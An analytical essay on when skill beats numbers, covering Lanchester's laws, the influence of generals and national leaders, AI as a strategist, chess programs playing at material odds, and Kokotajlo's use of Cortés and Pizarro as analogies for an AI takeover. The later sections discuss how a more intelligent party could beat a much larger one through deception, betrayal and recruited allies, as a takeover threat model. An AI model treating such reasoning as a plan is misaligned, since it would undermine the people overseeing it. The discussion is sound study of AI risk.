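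One ordinary partner makes a large difference to an exceptional fighter. A lone fighter who is ten times as effective as each opponent beats five at once 28% of the time. If he has an average partner and the enemy chooses targets at random, the pair wins 47% of the time. The partner adds only a tenth to their rate of killing and helps mostly by drawing fire away from the better fighter. If the five opponents can recognise the exceptional fighter and all attack him first, the pair's chance drops to 34%, which removes about two-thirds of the benefit of having a partner.

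The calculation leaves out fatigue, wounds and fear, and it assumes the opponents never get in each other's way. More detailed simulations also find that a group's strength isn't simply the sum of its members' strengths. In *Pick Two*, Vanlyssel and Anwar (2026) simulated an internet puzzle in which two animal species defend a person against seven others. Across 18,000 runs, a pair's success depended mostly on how the animals interacted and how their strength grew with numbers.

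The rules of this toy model affect its result. Vanlyssel and Anwar make an animal's durability grow more slowly than its weight, which favours many small animals over one large one. A bear that weighs as much as 1,200 rats can absorb only about 116 times as much damage as one rat, before counting its armour.

### Do the laws fit real battles?

In the best-known test of Lanchester's square law, *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954), the operations researcher J. H. Engel studied the battle for the Pacific island of Iwo Jima, where about 73,000 American troops landed in 1945 against 21,500 Japanese. The law closely matched the daily number of American troops if each Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as each American, presumably in large part because the defenders fought from bunkers and tunnels. Under the square law, a fivefold advantage in effectiveness makes up for only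 about 2.2 times as many enemies, and the Americans won with 3.4 times as many men.

Engel's analysis is weaker support than it seems, because he had no daily figures for Japanese losses and chose both effectiveness rates to match the battle he was explaining. Many formulas can fit one fairly smooth curve if the analyst can adjust two numbers.

*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used daily data for both sides in two large Second World War battles. None of the basic Lanchester laws fitted the data particularly well, or consistently better than the others. With suitable rates, the linear and square laws gave about the same result, so we can't tell from these data whether a force's strength grows in proportion to its numbers or to their square. Numbers still mattered throughout the battles from 1600 to 1973 discussed earlier.

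Large battles are a hard test of the square law because some units fight at close quarters, others fire from a distance, and many don't fight at all. Ardant du Picq complained of armies of 200,000 in which only half the men really fought. Under the square law, such an army has a quarter of the fighting value its size suggests. Fitting the law to official strength therefore gives the wrong rates, which also change from day to day as men hide or return.

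Napoleon's comparison exposes another limitation of Lanchester's laws. In both laws, the winner depends on the ratio of the two armies' numbers, so 300 against 300 must have the same winner as 100 against 100. Napoleon thought the French would win at 300 against 300 but called 100 against 100 even. If he was right, the French soldiers became more effective as their group grew. Lanchester's laws treat effectiveness as fixed, so they describe the effect of numbers once an army is organised but don't account for the effect of organisation.

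### Where prowess keeps its value

In these calculations, the larger side's advantage comes from many people striking at once, so anything that prevents this helps the better fighter. The simplest example is a narrow front. The fighter who is ten times as effective as each of his five opponents wins 62% of the time in a doorway where only one can reach him at a time, 44% if two can, 34% if three can, and 28% in the open, where all five can. Going from one attacker at a time to two lowers his chance of winning by 18 percentage points, more than going from two to five does.

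Surprise and range work by removing opponents before they can respond. If the same fighter puts two of the five out of action before the others react, his chance of winning rises from 28% to 58%. A weapon that outranges theirs has the same effect if he can use it while they approach. If only one of them gets close enough to strike back, he wins 91% of the time. Surprise also creates fear, which the calculation doesn't include. Ardant du Picq quotes Frederick the Great's saying that three men behind the enemy are worth more than fifty in front, because of their effect on morale.

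A skilled side can also gain when its opponents fail to stay together. Ardant du Picq calls Horace, the hero of a Roman legend, the first strategist. Left alone against three wounded enemies, Horace pretended to flee, and they followed at different speeds. He then turned and killed them one by one. A man of average skill would beat three unwounded opponents 4% of the time if he fought them at once and 12.5% of the time if he fought them in succession. Running away to separate them would therefore have tripled his chances.

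A smaller army can also defeat a larger one by fighting its parts separately. Suppose 100 soldiers face 150 who are equally good. Under the square law, the 100 lose if the 150 fight together. If the 150 arrive in three groups of 50, one after another, the 100 can defeat all three and have 50 men left, because 100² − 3 × 50² = 50². Napoleon did something similar in Italy in 1796, when he gathered his whole force and attacked an Austrian army whose three corps were out of contact with one another.

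Ardant du Picq thought that modern weapons would make the courage of individuals and small groups more important than ever, because soldiers spread out under fire and their officers can no longer see or direct them. But he also thought that strength and training protected soldiers less than they once had, because rifle and artillery fire was "fate in the form of iron and lead". A Roman soldier could see and block the men he fought, and he had comrades beside him to help.

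A lone fighter's chance of beating a group depends heavily on how hard he is to kill. Suppose someone kills five times as fast as an average opponent and is five times as hard to kill. These advantages multiply, so he is 25 times as effective and beats five opponents at once 57% of the time. If the opponents have weapons that hit skilled and unskilled people equally often, he is no longer harder to kill than they are, and his chance of winning falls to 10%.

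## How much do individual commanders and leaders change the result?

A general can change a battle by deciding where and when thousands of other people fight. People have long disagreed about whether generals really do this or only seem to. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, thought a commander's judgement was among the most important forces in war. The novelist Leo Tolstoy, who had served in the Crimean War, thought it hardly mattered.

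### Friction and judgement

In *On War* (1832), Clausewitz wrote that everything in war is simple, but that the simplest thing is difficult. He blamed friction, his word for the accidents, errors and delays that separate a plan from its execution. A battalion consists of many men, and any one of them can hold it up. Fog hides the enemy from one unit and rain makes another late. If a plan needs 20 units to arrive on time, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all 20 will is only 36%.

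Clausewitz concluded that the commander matters more because so much in war depends on chance. If events followed the plan, any competent officer could work out the right moves in advance, and a brilliant general would have nothing to add. Since they don't, the commander has to keep making new decisions, quickly and from unreliable reports. Clausewitz called the qualities this requires "military genius". They include *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a situation at a glance, and the determination to keep to a sound judgement when alarming reports come in.

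More accidents can make a commander's skill count for more, because a commander can respond to some of them. The contest success function leaves out such responses, so in it more chance always makes strength count for less. Suppose each accident loses the battle unless the commander reacts correctly, and that an average commander does so 80% of the time and an exceptional one 95% of the time.

| Accidents during the battle | Average commander wins | Exceptional commander wins | Shift, in percentage points |
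|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 15 |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 45 |
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 35 |

Up to a point, more accidents make an exceptional commander more valuable, but accidents that nobody can respond to make one less valuable. If a storm destroys the army half the time whatever anyone decides, every figure in the table halves, and the largest shift drops from 45 points to 22. Clausewitz's claim therefore holds for accidents that leave time for a decision, as long as there aren't so many that nobody could cope.

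### Tolstoy's objection

Tolstoy argued in *War and Peace* (1869) that commanders follow events and only imagine they direct them. His main example is Borodino, where Napoleon fought the Russians outside Moscow in 1812. Tolstoy went through Napoleon's orders for the day and claimed the army carried out none of them. Napoleon was too far away to see the fighting, and by the time a messenger reached him and returned, the situation had changed.

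Tolstoy also tried to explain why commanders appear to be in control. He argued that a ruler gives thousands of orders, most of which come to nothing, and that historians then pick out the few that match what happened and treat them as its causes. Napoleon spent years ordering preparations for an invasion of England that never took place, but people remember that he ordered the invasion of Russia. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) contrasts Tolstoy's view with John Keegan's view that the political story of the twentieth century can be told through the lives of six leaders, among them Lenin, Hitler and Churchill.

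The point about remembered orders is a good reason to distrust biographies, because a biographer starts with someone around whom great events took place, but it doesn't show that orders have no effect. Mikhail Kutuzov, the Russian commander who was Tolstoy's favourite general, gave up Moscow after Borodino to save his army, although some of his generals wanted to defend it. A different commander might have fought for the city and lost. To find out whether leaders matter, we would have to remove some of them at random and see what changed.

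### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken found something close to this experiment in the deaths of national leaders. Leaders usually leave office for reasons connected with how their country is doing. For example, voters tend to keep them during booms, and coups are rarer when growth is high. But a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy. Of 1,108 national leaders who held power in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 77 died in office from natural causes or accidents, and Jones and Olken had enough data to use 57 of these deaths.

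For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. A successor may be better or worse, so they didn't expect growth to move in a particular direction, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Instead they tested whether growth changed by more than it normally does from one five-year period to the next. The ratio of the observed variance to the normal variance, which they called J, was 1.31. It should be about 1 if leaders make no difference.

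We can convert J into the effect of a leader. Let θ be the change in annual growth when a leader's quality rises by one standard deviation, σ the normal year-to-year variation in growth, and T the number of years in each period. If the qualities of successive leaders are unrelated, then:

θ² = (J − 1) × σ² / T

With σ at 6 percentage points and T at 5 years, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year. After ten years under such a leader, a country would be about 15% richer than under an average one.

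The effect depended heavily on how much power the leader had. For autocrats, J was 1.62 and θ was 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Autocrats also mattered more in countries without a legislature or political party to restrain them. Leaders showed no effect on average in the poorest countries, though the samples were small. Jones and Olken suggest that weak state institutions may be the reason, since a leader can't do much without an administration to carry out decisions.

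Two checks support the result. Growth didn't predict when leaders would die, and the effect disappeared when Jones and Olken pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier. But growth isn't a contested outcome, because no opponent is trying to prevent it. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in wars and civil wars after leaders' deaths and found nothing unusual, but such conflicts are so rare that the study could easily have missed an effect.

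Their later paper, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), used assassination attempts. People are more likely to attack a leader in troubled times, but once someone has fired a gun or set off a bomb, whether the leader dies is largely a matter of luck. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off near where he had been speaking. Countries whose leaders narrowly survived therefore show roughly what would have happened in countries whose leaders were killed if the assassin had missed.

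Jones and Olken collected 298 assassination attempts on leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt. This difference is close to a shift, since it measures how much one person's presence changes the probability of a political outcome. The evidence on war was weaker. Successful assassinations seemed to intensify small conflicts and may have helped to end large ones.

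These studies show that leaders matter on average, but it is much harder to show that a particular leader did. Chance alone makes average growth over five years vary by about 2.7 points, almost twice the effect of a one-standard-deviation improvement in leadership. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of individual national leaders and found that few were statistically significant. A leader can therefore contribute a good deal to a country's growth even if no one can prove it.

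### Napoleon's wins above replacement

A general may fight dozens of battles, which gives us more results to work with. *Napoleon was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves it* (Arsht, 2017) adapts a baseball statistic called wins above replacement, which estimates how many more games a team wins with a given player than with an ordinary substitute. Arsht took 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia and used the sizes of the armies to predict how often an average general would have won each battle. A general's score is actual wins minus predicted wins, which amounts to the shift added up over a career. Napoleon scored highest with 16.7, and Julius Caesar came second with 7.4.

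Napoleon won 38 of his 43 listed battles. In an even battle, an average general wins half the time, so a victory adds 0.5 to a general's score and a defeat subtracts 0.5. If all of Napoleon's battles had been even, his score would have been 16.5. The adjustment for numbers therefore changed his score very little, and the ranking mostly reflects his wins and losses.

Luck can't explain Napoleon's 38 wins in 43 battles, though it could explain the five wins in a row that General Groves thought were enough to make a general great. A general with an even chance in every battle would win at least 38 of 43 about once in 8 million careers. But the strength of Napoleon's army could explain his record. In Tullock's formula with r = 3, an ordinary general whose army is twice as strong as its opponents wins eight battles in nine, or about 38 of 43. Arsht adjusts only for the size of the armies, so he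 credits the general with the effects of better training, better artillery and capable subordinates.

Napoleon also had some choice about when to fight, and a general who can avoid unfavourable battles will look better than one who can't. Adding up scores over a whole career favours generals with long careers. Alexander the Great won all nine of his listed battles, but nine wins in even battles would score only 4.5. Counting each battle as a win or a loss also makes Borodino a full victory for Napoleon, although the Russian army escaped and the campaign destroyed most of his own.

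Nolan (2019) broadens that last criticism in *Do Generals Matter?*, arguing that superior generals may win a battle or a campaign, but that endurance and resources decide long wars between major powers. Hannibal won at Cannae and Napoleon at Austerlitz, but both eventually lost. Their opponents absorbed early defeats, mobilised their societies and found allies.

A brilliant general can win every battle and still lose the war if his country runs out of soldiers first. Suppose he loses 10,000 men in each battle and inflicts 20,000 losses. If his country can raise 200,000 soldiers and the enemy can raise 500,000, he will have no army left after 20 victories, while the enemy will still have 100,000 men.

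Nolan supports his case with examples rather than a count, and he limits it to major wars, in which resources have the most time to take effect. He also praises leaders who stayed behind fortifications and refused to fight. Those were important decisions, and bolder leaders might have lost their armies. His evidence counts against equating good generalship with dramatic victories, but it doesn't show that any competent general would have got the same result.

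### How orders reach soldiers

As the earlier comparison of two armies of 100 showed, a commander can matter more than a fighter because one decision directs many people. But the decision only has this effect if the soldiers receive the order, understand it and carry it out. If an order passes through five levels of command and each passes it on correctly 90% of the time, it arrives intact 59% of the time. A plan that only half the army follows can be worse than no plan. Under Lanchester's square law, if half of an army attacks and loses before the other half arrives, the army has half the fighting strength it would have had if both halves had fought together.

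Soldiers also have to believe in the order. As ACOUP explains, a soldier in a pre-modern battle couldn't tell whether the plan was good, because the battlefield was large and his comrades blocked his view. He judged the commander instead. A general's reputation could therefore affect the result separately from the quality of his decisions, and an excellent plan might fail if his soldiers distrusted him.

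Junior officers turn much of what commanders order into action, and the evidence on how much they matter is unusually good. In *Frontline Leadership*, Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich used the records of 2.2 million Union Army soldiers in the American Civil War. They followed captains and their companies of about 100 men week by week, and used desertion to measure how well each captain held his company together. The army hadn't assigned captains based on their units' past performance.

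The three economists estimated each captain's quality from weeks without combat and then looked at what happened in battle. This avoids the circularity in Arsht's ranking, which infers a general's skill from the same victories it is meant to explain. According to Van Dam (2026), in *Frontline leaders are disappearing. The Civil War shows why that’s a problem*, units with below-median captains had about 1.7 times as many desertions around 19 major battles as units with above-median captains. The University of Warwick's *What makes an effective leader?* reports a rate nearly 42% lower under high-quality captains, which is about the same ratio. Some companies changed captains for nearly random reasons, and the results afterward suggest that the captains caused the difference.

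Van Dam also reports that a captain had more than three times as much influence on desertion as any general, but a general commands far more people. If the ratio describes the effect on each soldier, a general with 100 companies could still prevent about 30 times as many desertions as a single captain, although the 100 captains together would prevent more than the general.

Nobody could identify the good captains in advance. Companies that elected their captains would have done just as well choosing them at random, and the army promoted the best captains no faster than the worst. Good captains were also more likely to die in battle, probably because they led from the front.

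The study measures desertion, so it doesn't show how often a better captain turned a defeat into a victory. The analysis of battles from 1600 to 1973 discussed earlier did measure victory and found that leadership contributed to it, but the historians who scored leadership already knew who had won. Good estimates of how much a particular general changed the probability of victory are therefore scarce.

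### Is the age of the individual general over?

Edward Stringer, a retired senior officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, argues in *The age of the genius general is over* (Engelsberg Ideas) that the British military still overvalues flashes of individual brilliance. He says promotion favours officers who can quickly produce a plausible plan and argue for it confidently. That skill helps when the enemy is 20 minutes away, but Stringer thinks it prepares officers poorly for complicated strategic problems. He notes that many people credit the South with the best battlefield commanders of the American Civil War, but it lost to a side that made better use of finance, industry and modern communications.

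His case for a new era rests mainly on AI and networks. He expects AI to process far more data than any human staff could and to propose options that a general wouldn't think of, so a team of people and machines may make better decisions than one person relying on intuition. Headquarters have already grown very large. *Coup d'oeil or coup d'AI?*, a collection from the British Army research centre CHACR, discusses whether they could survive on a modern battlefield and whether automation might shrink them again.

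If Stringer is right, decisions will matter as much as before, but who the general is will matter less. In the earlier example with five accidents, the exceptional commander won 77% of the time and the average one 33%. If both had a staff that caught half of their mistakes, the exceptional commander would win 88% of the time and the average one 59%. The staff helps the average commander more, so the difference between them falls from 45 points to 29.

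The same CHACR collection includes a defence of the individual general by Jonathon Riley, a retired British lieutenant-general, although he isn't responding to Stringer. Riley accepts that AI could greatly strengthen a staff, but warns that an enemy could design deceptions to fool the AI. He also insists that the responsibility of command cannot be divided, and quotes Napoleon's remark that one bad general is better than two good ones. This is a sound argument for having one person in charge, because an army may do better following one mediocre plan than trying to follow two good ones, but it is not a reason to think that person must be a genius.

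Antonio Salinas and David Gioe, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, worry that commanders who rely on AI advice will stop taking bold risks. They cite the Athenian charge at Marathon, a bayonet charge at Gettysburg by Union troops who had nearly run out of ammunition, and Eisenhower's decision to launch the Normandy landings in June 1944 despite bad weather. They think an algorithm would have advised against all three.

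Nobody has tested this, and the Normandy example partly supports Stringer. Eisenhower knew of a 36-hour break in the storm because the Allies had weather data from the Atlantic that the Germans lacked. Acting on the forecast took courage, but the same decision would have been reckless without the forecast. Salinas and Gioe concede that survivorship bias distorts our view of boldness, since Gallipoli and Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union were also bold and both failed. They also accept that better information can make commanders more willing to take risks.

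### Would people follow an AI strategist?

An AI system that plans better than any general would still need people to carry out its plans. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, builds a mathematical model of this problem in an organisation. A strategist, human or AI, recommends what a manager should do. If the strategist has formal control, the recommendation becomes the decision. Otherwise, the manager follows it with probability ρ and uses their own judgement the rest of the time. If the strategist is right with probability q and the manager with probability m, the chance of a correct decision is:

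P(correct) = ρ·q + (1 − ρ)·m

Suppose an AI strategist is right 90% of the time and the manager 60% of the time. If the manager always follows the AI, 90% of the decisions are correct, but if the manager follows it one time in five, 66% are. With a human strategist who is right 75% of the time and whom the manager follows nine times in ten, 73.5% of the decisions are correct. The AI does better than this human only if the manager follows it more than 45% of the time.

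Formal control solves the problem and helps most when trust is low. In this example, giving the AI control raises the share of correct decisions by 24 percentage points if the manager would otherwise follow its advice one time in five, but by only 3 points if the manager would follow it nine times in ten. Gans expects people to trust AI most where data are plentiful and people can check its reasoning. If so, an AI strategist would need the least authority where its analysis is best. In war, there is often little relevant data and no chance to check a plan before acting on it, so an AI commander might need formal authority over people who doubt its judgement.

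Distrust does more damage when decisions have to fit together. If three managers each independently follow the strategy half the time, all three follow it only 12.5% of the time. Gans draws on work by the economist Eric van den Steen, who found that a strategy guides people less well when its author doesn't control the key decisions, because each person doubts that the others will follow it. Ardant du Picq's four strangers hesitate to attack the lion for much the same reason.

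Gans's model is a thought experiment with no data behind it, motivated by a *Star Trek* episode in which a crew distrusts its android captain until his plan succeeds. Gans admits that his contrast between analytical machines and intuitive humans extrapolates from stereotypes. In the model, managers are also as likely to follow bad advice as good. Managers who could tell the difference would benefit more from a strategist they only partly trusted.

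People may also trust an AI too much. Salinas and Gioe warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system that seems authoritative, especially under time pressure. Suppose that in an unfamiliar situation the AI is right only 40% of the time, while the manager is still right 60% of the time. If the manager follows the AI nine times in ten, only 42% of the decisions will be correct, compared with 60% without the AI.

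## How large a material disadvantage can superior skill overcome?

A general's record reflects both his skill and the army he commands, and it is hard to separate the two. This is easier in chess, because both sides start with identical pieces and there are no dice. A stronger player can even out a game by starting without some of their pieces, which is called giving odds. If two players are evenly matched when the stronger one starts without a rook, the difference in their skill is worth a rook.

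Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess, a lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of 76%, a lead of 400 gives 91%, and a lead of 1,000 gives 99.7%. International masters usually have ratings of about 2,400 and grandmasters 2,500 or more. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, is a little above 2,800.

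### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how large a material advantage an amateur needs to beat a superhuman chess program. The amateur was titotal, who estimated their own rating at about 1,100, and the program was Stockfish 14, rated 3,549. With equal material, the Elo formula gives the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million. The table uses the traditional piece values: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn.

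| Stockfish plays without | Material, amateur against Stockfish | Amateur's results |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 39 to 30 | Lost 1 game in 10 |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | Won 2 games in 4 |
| A rook | 39 to 34 | First win after about 50 games |
| A knight | 39 to 36 | Lost every game |

With an extra queen, titotal avoided big mistakes and traded pieces at every opportunity. Equal trades help the side that is ahead. At 39 points to 30, titotal had 30% more material than Stockfish, but after both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, or 50% more. An extra rook helped much less, because a rook starts in the corner and often enters the game late. By then, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

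The experiment was a reply to the AI safety educator Robert Miles, who had compared people fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. As titotal points out, an amateur with an extra queen can beat a grandmaster, and no level of intelligence can make up for every shortage of resources.

Such a limit must exist, since nobody can win a chess game with only a king. But the experiment probably underestimated it, because Stockfish isn't designed to play at odds. It looks for the best move against perfect replies, and when it starts a queen down, every move loses against them. Commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the version of the post on the forum LessWrong, explain that a strong human would complicate the game and set traps. One commenter had noticed that in lost endgames, Stockfish often moves its king away to delay checkmate as long as possible, which makes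 the win easier for a human who doesn't know how to finish the game.

### Programs trained to play at odds

Leela Chess Zero, a free program about as strong as Stockfish, has versions trained specifically for games at odds. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), even the best programs could not consistently beat players rated above 2,000 at odds before 2023. The paper also reports that looking at more positions improved the play of earlier Leela versions at odds up to a point, but beyond that they began to play like ordinary programs and got weaker. A new search method reduced this decline and added about 150 rating points against humans online. Skill at odds therefore includes judging which mistakes an opponent is likely to make, and a better understanding of perfect play can't replace that judgment.

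The improvement was large enough to reverse titotal's result. One LessWrong commenter says that the version of Leela that plays without a queen easily beats players of titotal's strength. Grandmasters also began to lose at smaller handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Leela played 18 games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing 2 and losing 2. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move.

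Humans do better with more time. In January 2025, the three-time US champion Joel Benjamin, then 60, played eight games against Leela, which started each game without a knight. Benjamin had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved almost instantly, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Benjamin won the match 4.5 to 3.5, the Vietnamese news site VnExpress reported in *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. He won the first two games by blocking the position with symmetrical pawns, which computers have long handled badly. He then played safely and took draws in several games where he was ahead.

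In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, even the world's best players lose to Leela despite its material handicap. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run Leela's odds programs, reported two matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players alive. At knight odds, Nakamura won one game, drew two and lost 13 (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). At rook odds, he lost 9.5 to 4.5, and Kaufman says Nakamura was surprised that the larger handicap didn't help him more (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

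The best evidence from slow games comes from *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). Seventeen players with an average rating of 2,166 faced the chess engine Leela, with 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money gave them a reason to try. Playing without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Every human who won had a Stockfish accuracy score of at least 97%, and some lost with scores above 90%. Leela performs about 600 rating points better in blitz, so the weaker player's thinking time matters a great deal.

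In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, even though many of its opponents were international masters. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won the prize, 20 points to 14. Kaufman next announced a similar contest in which Leela would play without its knights.

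The developers' estimates of who could expect an even match are:

| Leela plays without | Slow games | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Strong grandmaster (2,600) | Nobody |
| A rook | International master (2,400) | Perhaps the world's top five |
| Two knights | Strong amateur (2,000) | Probably a top grandmaster |
| A queen, for the human's knight | No estimate | Top grandmaster |
| A queen | No estimate | 2,300 to 2,400 |

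These figures are rough. The estimate for two knights in slow games comes from only five games, three of them against children aged 12 or 13. Online results may also overstate the program's strength, as *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* warns about its own collection of games.

In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objects that blitz proves little because people overlook simple threats when they have so little time. Kaufman accepts that Leela would perform several hundred points worse in long games, but says that titled players rarely agree to play them for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect. In the same discussion, Graham Laight points out that the program can't win or even draw from such a bad position unless the human makes a mistake. This is also true of slow games. A more skilled player overcomes a large material disadvantage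 by getting the opponent to make mistakes, so how large a disadvantage they can overcome depends on how often the opponent makes them.

### How much is a knight worth?

The rating gap needed to make up for a missing knight is larger among stronger players. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, says from his experience of playing his students that in quick games a player rated 2,400 can give a knight to someone rated about 1,800, an 1,800 player to a 1,400, a 1,400 to an 1,100, and an 1,100 to a 900. The knight is therefore worth 600 rating points between the strongest pair and 200 between the weakest. Kaufman thinks it is worth only about 50 among average eight-year-olds, because they constantly lose pieces anyway.

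The knight is worth even more at the highest level. VnExpress puts Leela's ordinary rating above 3,600, so if a 2,600 player can play it evenly at knight odds, the knight is worth about 1,000 rating points. Without the extra knight, the same player's expected score would be 0.3%. Ratings for humans and computers aren't strictly comparable, but extra material clearly protects players much better when they know how to use it.

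This makes it difficult to apply the results to war or politics. We don't know whether people fighting a much more intelligent opponent would resemble grandmasters, who can use an extra knight, or eight-year-olds, who can't, and generals have no equivalent of an Elo rating that could settle the question. One LessWrong commenter thinks that humans in the real world are more like a four-year-old playing a third game of chess.

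### What chess leaves out

Chess probably exaggerates the value of skill in some ways, because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and pieces always reach the squares they are moved to. A player who wins 99.7% of games would win only about 75% if coin tosses decided half of them. Another LessWrong commenter argues that in an uncertain world, greater intelligence helps on average over a long time but may not matter in any single contest. Someone much cleverer than a meteorologist, for example, would still struggle to predict the weather a year ahead.

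In other ways, chess gives a skilled player fewer options than a real conflict would. A player can't invent a new piece, hide one, get an opponent's piece to switch sides or decline to play. Players also take turns, so someone who thinks a thousand times faster still gets only one move at a time. Even titotal agrees that secret information, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side. Secrecy can help either side, though, because it makes both plans and deceptions harder to detect. A clever party with few resources might also look for allies instead of fighting openly.

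Chess also gives the side with more material an unrealistic advantage, because one player controls every piece. A large army or alliance has to get thousands of people to act together, and they can desert, hesitate or misunderstand orders. An opponent who can disrupt their coordination may not need to match their strength.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque

In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo looks at three sixteenth-century commanders who defeated much larger forces under these looser rules. He isn't a historian and relies mostly on Wikipedia, so the numbers are approximate.

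| Commander | European force | What he achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 at his landing in 1519, about 1,000 at the final assault in 1521 | Took the capital of the Aztec empire, which had several million people |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 in 1532 | Captured the emperor of the even larger Inca empire and ruled through puppets |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513 |

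Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with technology and cunning that are "better but not that much better" than its opponents'. He wants to show that an AI could take over without godlike abilities. Spanish horses, steel armour and guns were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but soldiers in armour could still die and gunpowder was scarce. Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and the training to use it would have conquered Mexico.

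Kokotajlo therefore thinks that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, largely because they had more experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports around Africa. The Incas had never dealt with anyone like Pizarro, who promised to come in peace and then kidnapped their emperor at the meeting. Kokotajlo calls this explanation a guess. He infers skill from success, as Arsht does in ranking generals.

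### Disease and chaos

Several readers replied that European diseases explain much of the Spanish success. One cited Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, a popular history that emphasises the spread of disease to the Americas. The timing in Mexico suggests that disease is not the full explanation. Smallpox apparently arrived with a Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, and it spread after he had taken the emperor hostage and later fled the capital. Kokotajlo adds that smallpox also killed Cortés's local allies, and that the capital's remaining defenders still fought hard.

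Disease mattered more in Peru. An epidemic had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's other sons fought a civil war over the throne. Pizarro reached the winner just after the war ended. Kokotajlo accepts that this kind of chaos helps a small force, but he doesn't think it undermines his conclusion.

The disagreement is about how much an epidemic weakens an empire. If 168 men face an army a thousand times as large and disease kills 90% of it, they still face a hundred opponents each. But an empire that loses its rulers, officers and farmers may lose far more than 90% of its ability to fight, because the survivors can no longer organise themselves. In that case, the epidemic explains much of Pizarro's success.

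Disease didn't help Afonso, which makes his campaign the best evidence for Kokotajlo's view. But it was a smaller feat, because he wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. His ships were better than his enemies', but he also won many battles on land.

### Were they just lucky?

How surprising these three conquests are depends on how many people tried, as with Richthofen's 80 victories. If each expedition had a 10% chance of success, the chance that three chosen in advance would all succeed is 1 in 1,000. But among 30 such expeditions, the expected number of successes is three, and the chance of at least three is 59%.

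Kokotajlo replies that there weren't many failures to ignore. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and dozens of other conquerors from the same region and period had smaller successes. He also says he hadn't heard of Afonso until he started writing, and found him after predicting from the first two cases that a third would exist.

This is weak evidence against pure luck, because he was looking for another success and didn't count the expeditions that failed. In his own account, the Inca ruler Manco, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet, rebelled, and his forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Pizarro might not be famous if his original force had been wiped out too.

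Kokotajlo's reply also weakens the case for using these men as examples of exceptional individuals. He argues that so many brilliant commanders are unlikely to have come from one small part of the world at the same time, so their success must have had shared causes, such as technology and experience. If so, another experienced Spaniard might have done about as well in Cortés's place. On this view, the expedition's arrival greatly changed the probability of conquest, much more than the choice of Cortés to lead it did.

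### The allies who did most of the fighting

Kokotajlo gives Cortés about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies at the final assault on Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spanish were therefore about 1% of their own side, and the two sides may have been roughly equal in size. Under Lanchester's square law, 1,000 Spaniards without allies would each have had to be 6,400 times as effective as an Aztec warrior to match 80,000 defenders.

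The hostility that brought these allies to Cortés predated his arrival. Many local peoples resented Aztec rule, and the city of Tlaxcala, where he took refuge after fleeing the capital, had already been considering rebellion. Some cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs, others tried to remain neutral, and some joined Cortés and then left him. His achievement was to hold enough allies together for long enough to take the capital.

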